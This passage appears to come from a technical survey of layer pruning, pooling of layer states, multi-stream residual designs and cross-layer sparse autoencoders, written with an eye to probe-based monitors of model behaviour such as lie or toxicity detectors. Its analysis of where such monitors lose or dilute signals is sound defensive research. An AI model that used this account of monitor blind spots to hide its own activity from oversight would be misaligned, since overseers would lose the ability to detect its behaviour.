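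Block Influence has the same baseline problem as any cosine score, since late layers would score lowest even if every layer added an equally long update in a new direction. Men and colleagues derive nearly the same decline with depth and conclude from it that deep layers may do little, which doesn't follow. But they also deleted layers one at a time and found that deleting layers with higher Block Influence tended to do more damage.

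Men and colleagues removed 9 of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B without retraining it, and its average score on 13 tests fell from 47.8 to 41.2, or 86% of the original. The 13-billion-parameter version kept 92% of its score after they removed 10 of its 40 layers.

These percentages overstate how much ability the pruned models keep, because they include correct guesses. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has four options per question, so a model that dropped from its original 45.4% to the 25% expected from guessing would still have kept 55% of its score. The average also hides a near-total failure on the news summary test, where the 7B model's score fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Men and colleagues acknowledge that pruning harms text generation more than multiple-choice answers. When they replaced the missing layers with small feed-forward modules and retrained the model, the summary score recovered only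 to 4.9.

The same layers can look redundant on one metric and essential on another. Men and colleagues also pruned a version of Llama 2 7B with compressed weights and measured its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Removing nine layers left the MMLU score at 43% but raised the perplexity from 8 to 41.

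Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of consecutive layers. For a block of n layers, they looked for the starting point that gave the smallest angle between the state entering the block and the state leaving it:

d = (1/π) arccos(cos(h_l, h_(l+n)))

"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" measures the angle between the residual stream entering a block of layers and the residual stream leaving it, at the last token of each text. After the block is removed, a short retraining on web text, which the paper calls healing, can repair the model.

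As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU stayed roughly flat and then fell abruptly to chance level. The drop came after they had removed about half the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B and 20% in the Qwen models. The loss on ordinary text instead rose steadily with every layer removed, even after healing. Any amount of pruning also made Llama 2 70B worse on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. They suggest that shallow layers hold much of the knowledge, while deeper ones matter more for reasoning.

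They also tried a simpler method that removes the deepest layers except the last, without measuring angles. Before healing, Llama 2 70B fell to nearly random guessing after losing far fewer layers with this method than with the angle-based one. After healing, the two methods gave similar results. Which layers one can remove therefore depends on the healing that follows.

Sun and colleagues made versions of Llama 2 7B that skipped some layers, then tried to repair them by retraining on a set of science questions. Retraining raised scores when the model skipped fewer than 30% of its layers but lowered them when it skipped more.

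### Training a model to stop early

An early exit drops every layer after a certain point and applies the model's output step to the state there, as the logit lens does. In an ordinary model this often gives poor predictions, because the model was trained to predict only from the last state. *LayerSkip* (2024), from Meta, skips layers at random during training, later ones more often than earlier ones, and adds a loss on predictions made from intermediate layers through the same output step.

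When the trained model generates text, its early layers draft several tokens, and the remaining layers then check and correct them. Checking several tokens at once is faster than producing them one at a time. The method ran up to 2.16 times as fast on summaries and 1.82 times as fast on code. The speedup depends on the early layers often predicting the right token, but the later layers still run and determine the final output. The model's tolerance for early exits also comes partly from its special training, so it is weak evidence about models without that training.

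### A small change that later layers amplify

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that removing the layer with the lowest Block Influence score can take a transformer from getting every answer right to getting every answer wrong. They construct such a transformer for any set of distinct labelled inputs and any score above zero, however small. The lowest-scoring layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify, while other layers make large changes that don't affect the answer.

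In a toy example, the residual stream holds three numbers and starts at (100, 0, 0). The model answers "yes" if the second number ends above 50. Layer 1 adds 1 to the second number, layer 2 adds 50 to the third, and layer 3 adds 99 to the second number if that number is positive.

| Layer | State after the layer | Block Influence | Answer if this layer is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100, 1, 0) | 0.00005 | no |
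| 2 | (100, 1, 50) | 0.11 | yes |
| 3 | (100, 100, 50) | 0.25 | no |

The full model outputs "yes". Pruning by Block Influence would remove layer 1 first, which would change the output. Only layer 2 could be removed without changing it.

Similarly, layer 16 of OLMo, an open language model, has a very low cosine-based score, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues then compared cosine scores with the effect of removal for 28 middle layers in each of Pythia, Mistral and OLMo. The correlation was moderate in Pythia (−0.46) and weak in the other two (−0.23 and −0.15).

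They also report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This sounds worse than it is, because a rank that is off by one counts as an error. By the same measure, a random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time. The rate of large errors they report, 53.6%, is more informative.

As an alternative, they propose measuring the damage directly and subtracting the score expected from guessing:

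relevance = 1 − max(A_without − r, 0) / (A_full − r)

A_full and A_without are the model's accuracy with and without the layer, and r is the accuracy of guessing. If the full model scores 75%, guessing scores 25% and removing the layer lowers accuracy to 50%, the relevance is 0.5. A negative value means removing the layer raised accuracy.

By this measure, a layer's importance varied greatly with the task, whereas cosine scores had looked similar on every dataset. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems but by only about 1% on a set of coding problems. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics problems and lowered it by about 6% on the coding problems.

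The new score also weakens the claim that common-sense reasoning needs every layer. Hinostroza and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama 3 8B by how much removing each one hurt performance on HellaSwag's training questions. They could then remove 22% of the layers and keep accuracy above 75%. The immediate decline that Gromov and colleagues saw on this test may therefore come partly from how they chose which layers to remove.

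### Choosing an answer and writing one out

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that multiple-choice tests understate the damage from removing layers. They removed 25% of the layers from several models and retrained the pruned models on answers written by the unpruned versions, which worked better than retraining on standard datasets. One pruned Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its score on classification tests, where a model only has to rank a fixed list of answers. It kept 63.4% on generative tests, which require worked mathematics, code and summaries.

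They then made recovery as easy as they could within their budget by retraining all the weights on solutions to GSM8K's training problems and testing the models on new problems from the same source. Llama rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning, and Mistral 7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

Much longer retraining might close the gap, and Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that recovery is impossible. They examined a public Llama model that had lost half its layers and then learned from a larger model's outputs over about 94 billion tokens. After further training on self-generated answers, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the score of a comparison model. The Llama model had lost twice as large a share of its layers as the comparison model, so this result is only suggestive.

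One possible reason generation suffers more is that small errors accumulate. If a solution needs 1,000 correct steps and pruning lowers the reliability of each step from 99.99% to 99.9%, the chance of getting them all right falls from 90% to 37%. Accuracy on a single-step test would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

But accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Llama and gave it 200 short calculations, such as (7 + 5) − 6. They checked only the first token of the answer, so there were no earlier steps in which errors could build up. Accuracy still dropped substantially when the missing layer was near the middle. The same removals tended to hurt GSM8K scores. In Qwen 2.5, removing layer 23 sharply increased the number of unmatched brackets in code.

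Deleting a layer also gives later layers an unusual state, which alone could disrupt a skill located elsewhere. These failures therefore don't prove that the missing layers contained the arithmetic or the bracket matching. Bad prose can't be the sole cause, because the text was often still fluent near the sharp drops in mathematics and coding. Removing layer 24 of Mistral had the opposite effect, making the model ramble after a valid answer without lowering its scores.

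Gromov and colleagues' results are also evidence that length is not the only cause. When Llama 2 70B had to write out its reasoning on MMLU before answering, its accuracy again stayed flat through substantial pruning. The test may not have been very sensitive, though, because writing out the reasoning had already lowered the unpruned model's accuracy from about 69% to 43%.

Long chains of reasoning are much more fragile. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models trained to reason at length before answering. They allowed between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The full models improved with more reasoning. With one of its 36 layers removed, Qwen3-8B still improved in most cases, but with two or three removed it gained little. In s1.1-7B, removing one layer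 substantially weakened the benefit of more reasoning, and removing two eliminated it.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU declined only gradually over the same range of pruning. One of the three harder tests has just 30 problems, so its percentages are noisy, but the pattern also appeared on the other two. Some pruned models got stuck in loops. In one solution, s1.1-7B found the right prime, 17, and then kept repeating the same statement about divisibility.

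Retraining Qwen3-8B on 10,000 worked solutions restored part of the lost accuracy. The gap to the full model still widened as the reasoning got longer, so retraining had not restored the ability to benefit from more reasoning. Drawing up to 32 separate attempts per problem did not close the gap either.

### Redundant by which test?

If some layers were simply redundant, different methods of looking for them should identify the same ones. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, using Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with about 8 billion parameters. They removed seven or nine layers, chosen using one of two calibration objectives: low perplexity on web text, or a large margin between right and wrong answers on common-sense questions.

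The layers selected under the perplexity objective were mostly neighbours in the middle and later parts of the network, while those selected under the question-based objective were more spread out. The table shows one example from Qwen3 8B, where the same search method removed nine layers under each objective.

| | Full model | Layers chosen by perplexity | Layers chosen by common-sense questions |
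|---|---|---|---|
| Average perplexity on three text collections | 15.6 | 27.6 | 966.6 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.6% | 44.9% | 85.6% |
| HellaSwag | 74.9% | 54.6% | 51.8% |
| Average over six tests | 74.1% | 54.4% | 60.1% |

The model in the last column answers yes/no questions almost as well as the original but is useless for predicting general text. Of Kim and colleagues' comparisons, this one shows the largest difference in average accuracy between the two objectives. In their other comparisons, the choice of search method affected accuracy about as much as the choice of objective. They also changed the objective and the calibration data together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and they ran each setting only once.

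The search methods chose different sets of layers even when they used the same objective. Kim and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of layers that two sets share by the number that appear in either, so two sets of seven that share five layers score 0.56. Under the perplexity objective, agreement averaged 0.63 for the Llama models and 0.36 for Qwen3.

This is less surprising if we think of redundancy as a property of a set of layers. Two layers can each seem removable when tested alone, even though the model needs at least one of them, as with the name-supplying heads and their backups in GPT-2 small.

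Garcia found similar disagreement between selection methods in Qwen3-8B. Removing layer 7, the best single choice by CKA similarity, raised perplexity by 9.6%. Removing layer 17, chosen because swapping neighbouring layers there changed the output least, raised it by only 2.5%. Pruning based on his swap and replacement tests also led to very different losses in this model, but to about the same loss in Llama 3.1 8B.

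A claim of functional redundancy therefore needs several qualifications, which can be written as a condition. A set of layers S is redundant in a model M if

score_T(R(M without S)) ≥ score_T(M) − ε

where T is the task with its scoring rule, R is whatever retraining or other repair follows the removal, and ε is the loss one is willing to accept. Changing any of these can change the answer. The nine layers that Men and colleagues removed satisfy the condition if T is MMLU and fail it if T is perplexity. The deepest layers of Llama 2 70B satisfy it on MMLU with healing but fail it without.

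In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) tested 3,018 deletions of consecutive layers in three transformers that reconstruct camera positions and 3D scenes from sets of images. They used seven measures of error on four datasets. The removable layers were mostly early ones, with a smaller group near the end, and this pattern held across models, datasets and measures. The damage from deleting two separate groups was close to the sum of the damage from deleting each alone. In one model, removing 16 of 36 layers and applying a simple linear correction raised the average error in camera position only from 0.36 to 0.37 metres.

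Zhang and colleagues don't know why the pattern is so consistent. A likely reason is that all seven measures concern the same task, whereas tests of language models range from recalling facts to doing arithmetic.

For a monitor, T would be its detection task, which none of these pruning experiments measured. A layer that the model can lose without failing MMLU may therefore still hold the clearest signal of the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch. Deleting a layer also differs from leaving its state out of the monitor's input, because the model still runs the layer in the second case.

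## Ways to combine layers, and when combining them is valid

A monitor can lose what a layer computed even when the model runs in full. Its designers usually want one short vector or one score per token, but a 32-layer model produces 32 states for each token, so they have to combine the states. Because the states are running sums, we can work out exactly what each method of combining them keeps.

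### Six ways to combine layers

The table compares six common methods at one token position, for a model with 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide.

| Method | Formula | Numbers passed on | What one can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (h_1 + ... + h_L) / L | 4,096 | One fixed blend of the updates |
| Maximum | the largest value of each coordinate across layers | 4,096 | Each coordinate's peak, but not its layer |
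| Learned weighted sum | a_1h_1 + ... + a_Lh_L | 4,096 | One learned blend |
| Concatenation | (h_0, h_1, ..., h_L) | 135,168 | Every state and every update |
| Stacked scores | (w_1·h_1, ..., w_L·h_L) | 32 | One score per layer |
| Attention over layers | α_1h_1 + ... + α_Lh_L, with weights that depend on the input | 4,096 | One blend, different for each input |

Concatenation keeps everything, since subtracting neighbouring states gives back each update, f_l = h_l − h_(l-1). A linear probe on the concatenated states has a separate weight vector w_l for each state. Regrouping its score by update gives

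w_0·h_0 + w_1·h_1 + ... + w_L·h_L = u_0·h_0 + u_1·f_1 + ... + u_L·f_L

where u_j = w_j + w_(j+1) + ... + w_L. Some choice of w produces any desired u, so this probe can do anything that a probe on the updates could. To read only what layer 10 wrote, for example, it can put the weights u on h_10 and −u on h_9.

The drawback is that the concatenated vector takes up about 270 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, or 270 megabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens. A linear probe with 135,168 weights can fit 10,000 training examples perfectly even if their labels are random, which a probe with 4,096 weights almost never can. The larger probe therefore needs a lot of data or a strong penalty on its weights.

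Averaging the layers' states requires storing only one extra vector per token, which the monitor can update as the model runs. But many different sets of states have the same mean, so the states can't be recovered from it. A learned weighted sum can weight layers differently, but a linear probe w on the sum applies the weights a_l w to layer l, where a_l is that layer's weight in the sum, so the probe reads every layer along the same direction.

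Taking the maximum of the layers' states works on each coordinate separately, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) combine into (1, 1), which is not the state at either layer. It also misses a signal that pushes a coordinate from 0 down to −3 if that coordinate is 0 at other layers. Taking the maximum of the layers' scores instead suits brief signals better, but it increases false alarms. If each of 32 layers has a false-alarm rate of 1% and their errors are independent, about 28% of harmless inputs will set off at least one layer.

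Stacking trains a separate probe on each layer and passes the scores to a second classifier. This takes little compute, and an operator can see which layers gave high scores. But each probe learns only what is useful at its own layer. Suppose one coordinate contains random noise at layer 9, and the same noise plus a signal at layer 10. Subtracting the two would isolate the signal. The noise alone doesn't help the layer 9 probe classify, so its score won't capture the noise, and the second classifier can't subtract it.

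Attention over layers chooses new weights for every input. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, first pool the tokens within each layer into a vector v_l and then pool these vectors over layers. Their simpler learned version scores every layer with one shared vector w:

s_l = tanh(w·v_l)

α_l = exp(s_l) / (exp(s_0) + ... + exp(s_L))

The tanh function keeps each score between −1 and 1, which limits how selective the weights can be. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers plus the embedding, so equal weights would be 3.4% each, and the largest possible weight is e/(e + 28/e), or 21%. The result is therefore always a blend of many layers. The formula also has no term for depth, so shuffling the layer vectors would not change the result.

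The more powerful version, multi-head self-attention, lets the layer vectors interact before pooling. On Llama 3.2 3B, plain pooling added about 3,000 parameters, the shared scoring vectors about 100,000 and self-attention 35 million. The average time per prompt was 26.4 milliseconds without a probe, 29.7 with plain pooling, 30.9 with the scoring vectors and 40.3 with self-attention. Detection of toxic prompts improved in the same order on three models, but each version applies the same operation to tokens as to layers, so the improvement can't be credited to layer pooling alone.

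Some language models use attention over depth internally, which gives a cleaner test of what summing loses. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba, compares 28-layer models in which each attention or feed-forward block takes in a weighted mix of earlier outputs. The training loss was 1.762 when every earlier output was available separately, 1.770 when the outputs were first summed in pairs, and 1.773 when they were summed in fours. The ordinary running sum gave 1.789. Summing two neighbouring outputs lost about 30% of the improvement, even though these models could adapt to the summing during training.

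### What a mean does to each update

The update f_j first appears in h_j and is then part of every later state, so it occurs in L − j + 1 of the L states. Averaging h_1 to h_L therefore gives

mean = h_0 + the sum of ((L − j + 1)/L) f_j over all layers j

In a mean over 32 layers, update f_1 has a weight of 1, f_17 has 1/2 and f_32 has 1/32. More generally, if state h_l has weight a_l in a weighted sum, update f_j has weight a_j + a_(j+1) + ... + a_L. If no a_l is negative, as in a mean or in attention, a later update can never have more weight than an earlier one, even when the weights are learned. Isolating f_20 therefore requires a negative weight: +1 on h_20 and −1 on h_19.

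Norm growth pulls the other way, because later updates are often longer. Suppose each update is 4.5% longer than the one before, matching the rate at which the stream's norm grew in GPT-2 XL. The last state is then almost four times as long as the first and has that much more influence on the mean. Relative to the first update, update j contributes

((33 − j)/32) × 1.045^(j−1)

| Update | Weight in the mean | Length | Contribution |
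|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.49 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 2.31 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 3.91 | 0.12 |

The growth roughly evens out the first 20 updates, but the last one still almost disappears.

Averaging shrinks a signal more if the model later erases it. Suppose layer 10 writes a vector v and layer 12 writes −v. The mean contains v at only 2/32, or one sixteenth, of its original size, because v is present in just two of the 32 states, h_10 and h_11.

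### How much averaging can gain

Averaging is attractive because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose each of n layers gives a reading of the same quantity with an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two layers have a correlation of r. The variance of the mean is then

(n + n(n − 1)r) / n² = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For 32 layers this gives:

| Correlation r | Variance of the mean | Equivalent number of independent readings | Layers that must hold the signal for the mean to beat one layer |
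|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 32 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.9 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 32 |

At a correlation of 0.95, averaging 32 layers reduces the variance by about 5%, and even infinitely many layers would not reduce it by more than that. The third column is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), a calculation similar to the one Gahtan and colleagues use for effective depth. The last column follows because a signal held by k of the 32 states has k/32 of its size in the mean, and this loss has to be smaller than the reduction in noise for averaging to help. With r at 0.95, a signal missing from even one layer makes the mean worse than a single layer that has it. Here r is the correlation between the errors of the probes' scores, which the cosine similarity between states does not determine.

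If the signal written at layer 10 and erased at layer 12 shifts the reading at layer 10 by three standard deviations, and the noise is normally distributed, a probe at that layer has an AUROC of 0.98. Averaging all 32 layers shrinks the shift to three sixteenths of a standard deviation but hardly changes the noise, so the AUROC falls to 0.55. Even if the errors at all 32 layers were independent, it would be only 0.77.

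Because the noise in the two layers is highly correlated, averaging them barely reduces it, but subtracting one from the other removes most of it. The noise in h_10 − h_9 has a variance of 2(1 − 0.95) = 0.1, so the signal is now about 9.5 standard deviations. A probe on the concatenated states can learn this subtraction, but a probe on the mean can't recover the difference.

Layers also differ in how noisy they are. Take two layers with the same signal, error variances of 1 and 4, and an error correlation of 0.95. Their plain average has an error variance of 2.2, which is higher than that of the better layer alone. The best weights are 1.75 and −0.75, which reduce the variance to about 0.33. The noisier layer helps only because the probe can subtract it. Attention weights can't be negative, so they couldn't use the layer this way.

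### Do directions keep their meaning?

Averaging residual stream states across layers is valid when a direction represents the same thing at every layer, activations have matching scales across layers, and the signal persists in the stream. Averaging also removes information about where and in what order something happened, so it is suitable only when that information isn't needed.

To test how well a readout transfers between layers, Belrose and colleagues applied the tuned lens trained for one layer of Pythia 12B to a different layer and measured how far its loss rose above the loss at its own layer. This penalty was generally low for nearby layers and grew with distance. It also tended to be higher when the two layers' states had less similar covariances, which describe how the coordinates vary together. Across pairs of layers, the rank correlation between the penalty and covariance similarity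 was −0.78.

The drift was abrupt in places. Layer 4 introduced two coordinates with very high variance, and lenses transferred worse from layers with these coordinates to layers without them than in the other direction. The final layer's covariance also often differed sharply from that of the layers just before it. Pooling a few neighbouring layers is therefore safer than pooling the whole network, and the first and last few layers are the least suitable for pooling.

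This is only indirect evidence about monitors. The lens was scored on next-token predictions averaged over ordinary text, and that average can stay good even if the one direction a monitor uses has changed. A more direct test is to train the monitor's probe at each layer and run it unchanged at all the others. The monitor can then pool only layers between which the probe transfers well.

The effect of drift also depends on whether the probe is trained before or after the layers are averaged. Suppose a lie adds (1, 0) to the states in the first half of the network and (0, 1) in the second half. The mean shifts by (0.5, 0.5), and a probe trained on the mean can detect this shift. A probe trained at an early layer, with its scores then averaged over all layers, would get only half its usual signal. If the lie instead adds (−1, 0) in the second half, the mean doesn't shift, so both probes fail.

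### Do the layers have matching scales?

Without some correction, a state that is twice as long counts twice as much. The simplest remedy is to divide each state by its root mean square before pooling, but this strengthens the bias towards early updates. With 32 equally long updates at right angles to each other, the first update has 32 times the weight of the last in a plain mean and 56 times after normalisation, because normalising gives more relative weight to the early states, which contain little besides the first update. After normalisation, the monitor also can't recover the updates by subtracting one state from the next unless it has stored each state's original length.

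Language models that attend over depth deal with part of the scale problem. In the design called Attention Residuals, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) writes it, block t gives the earlier output o_i the weight

α_(t,i) = softmax of q_t·RMSNorm(o_i) over the earlier outputs

where q_t is a learned vector. A long output can't win a high weight through its length alone. But the normalisation applies only to the calculation of the weights, so two outputs of length 1 and 10 that get equal weights still contribute in a ratio of 1 to 10. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a language model of that name, adds that the learned gain in RMSNorm can bring back differences in size even in the weights. Its designers kept the gain because the model performed better with it.

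The amount of correction needed varies between models because some designs limit norm growth. Srivastava and Kanan list several, including one that divides each block's normalised input by √(l+1) and another that normalises the block's output. Scaling factors fitted to one model may therefore not suit another.

### Does the signal persist?

A signal may not stay in the stream to the end, so the last state is not always the best place to read it. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared every layer in several kinds of language model, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, on 32 tasks that use a model's states to represent texts, such as classifying, clustering and reranking them. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

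Picking the best of many layers gives the intermediate ones some advantage by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a 16% improvement. The result doesn't prove that later layers erase the information, though. Clustering, for example, compares whole states, so a late layer can do badly because it has added a lot of content about the next token to the information the task needs. A trained probe might still find that information in the last layer. Patrawala and colleagues' finding that a layer can fully reverse parts of the previous layer's update is better evidence of removal.

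A mean over all layers is a compromise between these cases. It gives late updates low weights, which reduces late content that would otherwise swamp an older signal. It does badly when a signal appears late or lasts for only a few layers. Someone who knows roughly where the signal is strongest can average a short run of layers there. If v is present only in h_10 and h_11, the mean of h_9 to h_12 keeps half of it, while the mean over all layers keeps a sixteenth.

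### Where and in what order

Averaging layers is unreliable for questions about the process itself, such as whether a model recognised a request as harmful before or after it started planning a reply. The mean of 32 layers contains the same contribution, v, whether layer 1 writes v or layer 17 writes 2v.

Attention weights don't reliably show which layers contain the evidence either. Meyoyan and Del Corro's classifier put weight on layers 17 to 28 for prompts it correctly flagged as toxic, and mostly on the last two layers for harmless prompts. When it misclassified a prompt, the weights tended to match those typical of the wrong answer. So the weights show which layers the classifier relied on, but it can give layer 17 little weight even when that layer contains evidence that a prompt is toxic.

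Probes on updates better show which layer adds information, because a state also contains everything that earlier layers wrote. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on the updates h_(l+1) − h_l, mainly in Qwen3. The inputs were word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat", which follows the rule ABBA. They tested the rule classifier on words absent from its training set, so it could not succeed by memorising them. It identified rules best from the updates of middle layers. A second classifier, trained to identify the visible word, did worse over the same range of layers.

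This is decent evidence that the middle layers write information about the rule. It doesn't show that they are the first to write it, because a layer can copy or strengthen something already in the stream. A probe on updates may also detect erasure, since −v contains as much linear information as v. Comparing the update with the residual stream before and after it can help distinguish writing from erasure.

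Updates are also easier for an attention mechanism to tell apart. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, trained language models whose layers attend over either earlier states or earlier updates. In a 28-layer model with about half a billion parameters, the highest attention weight in deep layers fell to about 0.2 over states but stayed around 0.6 over updates, because neighbouring states are so similar that they get similar scores. Luo and colleagues call the weights over states near-uniform, but this is an overstatement, since equal weights over 28 sources would each be below 0.04.

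In a larger, 7.6-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 17.4 with an ordinary running sum, 18.6 with attention over states and 16.0 with attention over updates. However, the two attention versions also differed in a second way, because the updates version added the attended content to the normal stream while the states version replaced the stream. The states version was also Luo and colleagues' own reconstruction of Attention Residuals, and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* describes the original as attending over the outputs of individual blocks. The weights are therefore better evidence about monitors than the perplexities. A monitor that uses attention to find a brief signal should probably attend over updates.

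### Models with several parallel streams

Subtraction stops working in models with hyper-connections, the design with several parallel streams that DeepSeek-V4 uses. In the notation of *DeepSeek-V4*, the difference between successive states is

X_(l+1) − X_l = (B_l − I)X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

where I is the identity matrix, B_l mixes the streams, and A_l and C_l set what the layer reads and where it writes. Only the second term comes from the layer's own computation. The first is older content that moved between streams, and removing it requires B_l, which changes with the input.

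The sum of the streams avoids this problem. Every column of B_l sums to one, so mixing moves content between streams without changing the total. Writing x_l for the sum of the streams and c_l for the sum of the write weights in C_l,

x_(l+1) = x_l + c_l F_l(A_l X_l)

The total is therefore an ordinary running sum, and subtraction recovers each layer's output up to the factor c_l. In practice this is approximate, because DeepSeek-V4 enforces the constraint with 20 rounds of rescaling, which don't reach an exact solution.

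Layers read weighted mixes of the streams rather than their total. If one layer writes v to stream 1 and a later layer writes −v to stream 2, the two writes cancel in the total, but a layer that draws mainly on stream 1 still receives v. Averaging the streams is therefore a second kind of pooling, and it can also hide writes through cancellation.

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* reports that the streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models, start out identical but have an average cosine similarity of only 0.40 from layer 1 onwards. The average of four equal-length vectors with that similarity has (1 + 3 × 0.40)/4, or 55%, of the squared length of each vector. Reading one fixed stream is no safer, because most blocks read mainly from streams 0 and 1 in layers 0 to 21 and mainly from streams 2 and 3 after that.

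A typical block uses about two of the four streams, but the less-used ones still matter for some tasks. When the researchers kept only the two largest write weights for each token at each block, the score on a broad knowledge test stayed at 85.4%, but the score on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.8% to 58.2%. Keeping the three largest weights had little effect on either score.

Smaller models can behave quite differently. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) studied small four-stream models in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*. A single stream came to dominate reading, writing and norm growth, and it also held most of the interpretable features. They suggest that a small early advantage grows over training, because a stream that receives more updates gains a larger norm and then contributes more to later blocks. Giving each stream slightly different learned scaling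 at the start reduced the imbalance and improved the models' predictions. Reading only the dominant stream might be enough for such a model, but the DeepSeek results show that this has to be checked for each model.

Similarity between streams doesn't reliably show which ones a monitor can leave out. In a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, *Ablate and Rescue* set pairs of streams to zero and then restored one of the two. Streams 0 and 2 had similar states, and restoring stream 0 repaired 81% of the damage, while restoring stream 2 repaired 75%. Streams 1 and 3 also had similar states, but restoring stream 3 repaired 82% and restoring stream 1 only 67%.

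The last step before the output needs care too. Lin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *HyperDFlash*, explain that DeepSeek-V4 merges its streams with a separate gate for each one:

y = α_1H_1 + α_2H_2 + α_3H_3 + α_4H_4

H_1 to H_4 are the final streams, and each gate α depends on all of them. No fixed linear map can reproduce this gated combination for every input, so a logit lens that averages the streams would give the output step a vector that it was not trained on. Using the model's own gates avoids this problem and needs only about 65,000 parameters, compared with 67 million for a general linear map from the four streams to one.

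Other multi-stream designs are easier to decompose. The Qwen3.8-Next report describes four streams with no mixing between them. Each block adds its output to every stream, scaled by one number per stream, so subtracting an earlier state of a stream from a later one again isolates what the blocks in between wrote. The designers used this structure to split each block's input exactly into the contributions of earlier blocks. In a 20-layer model, layer 0's attention-type block supplied 13.8% of the input to the attention block in layer 15, compared with 2.0% in a matching single-stream model. One stream preserved this early content over many layers, while the other three mostly connected nearby blocks. A probe on that one stream would therefore pick up very little of what later layers wrote.

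The designers also tried letting each block use only two of the four streams. Training loss and benchmark scores hardly changed before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but quality clearly dropped afterward. A test on the base model alone would have made the unused streams look redundant.

With Attention Residuals, each block receives a newly weighted mix of earlier outputs, so the difference between two successive inputs reflects changes in the weights as well as new output. Many of these models also sum outputs in groups. The AliceAI model groups four layers at a time, so subtracting successive inputs works only within a group. In all of these designs, a monitor can avoid the problem by recording each block's output directly, before the model scales it or adds it to anything.

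## One feature dictionary for many layers

Pooling combines whole states, so it can dilute a signal that only a few layers carry. Researchers can instead break each state into separate features and record where each one is active. They usually learn a different set of features for every layer, but some newer designs learn one set for the whole network. These designs let researchers test directly whether different layers hold the same features. The main risk is that merging repeated features may also merge distinct steps of a computation.

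### Sparse autoencoders and repeated features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the many variants, most of which build on this form:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + b′

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + ... + z_m)

Here h is the state, ĥ is the rebuilt state and z_i is the activation of feature i. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and column i of D is the direction that feature i adds to the rebuilt state. The loss penalises both rebuilding errors and active features, and λ sets the balance between them. The columns of D have a fixed length of 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty on active features by shrinking every activation and lengthening the directions to match.

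The dictionary can hold more features than the stream has numbers if few features are active at once. Suppose the stream is two numbers wide, the dictionary has three directions 120 degrees apart, and the encoder E uses the same directions. The state (3, 0) lies along the first direction. Its dot product with each of the others is −1.5, which ReLU sets to zero, so the autoencoder rebuilds the state exactly from one feature. But if two features are each present at strength 1, each gets an activation of 0.5, so the rebuilt state is half as long as it should be.

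Training a separate autoencoder at each layer produces many copies of the same feature. If no later layer erases what layer 3 writes, the autoencoder at every later layer has to learn it again. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five layers. Two features are present in all five, and the model combines them into a third that is present in the last three. Separate autoencoders need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features to describe these three.

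Matching the copies afterwards is difficult, partly because training is unstable. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features.

### Three shared designs

| Design | Takes in | Rebuilds | Activations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer autoencoder | One state at a time, from any layer | The same state | One per feature at every layer |
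| Crosscoder | The states at all layers together | All of those states | One per feature |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The stream at one layer | The outputs of that layer's feed-forward block and all later ones | One per feature, at the layer it reads |

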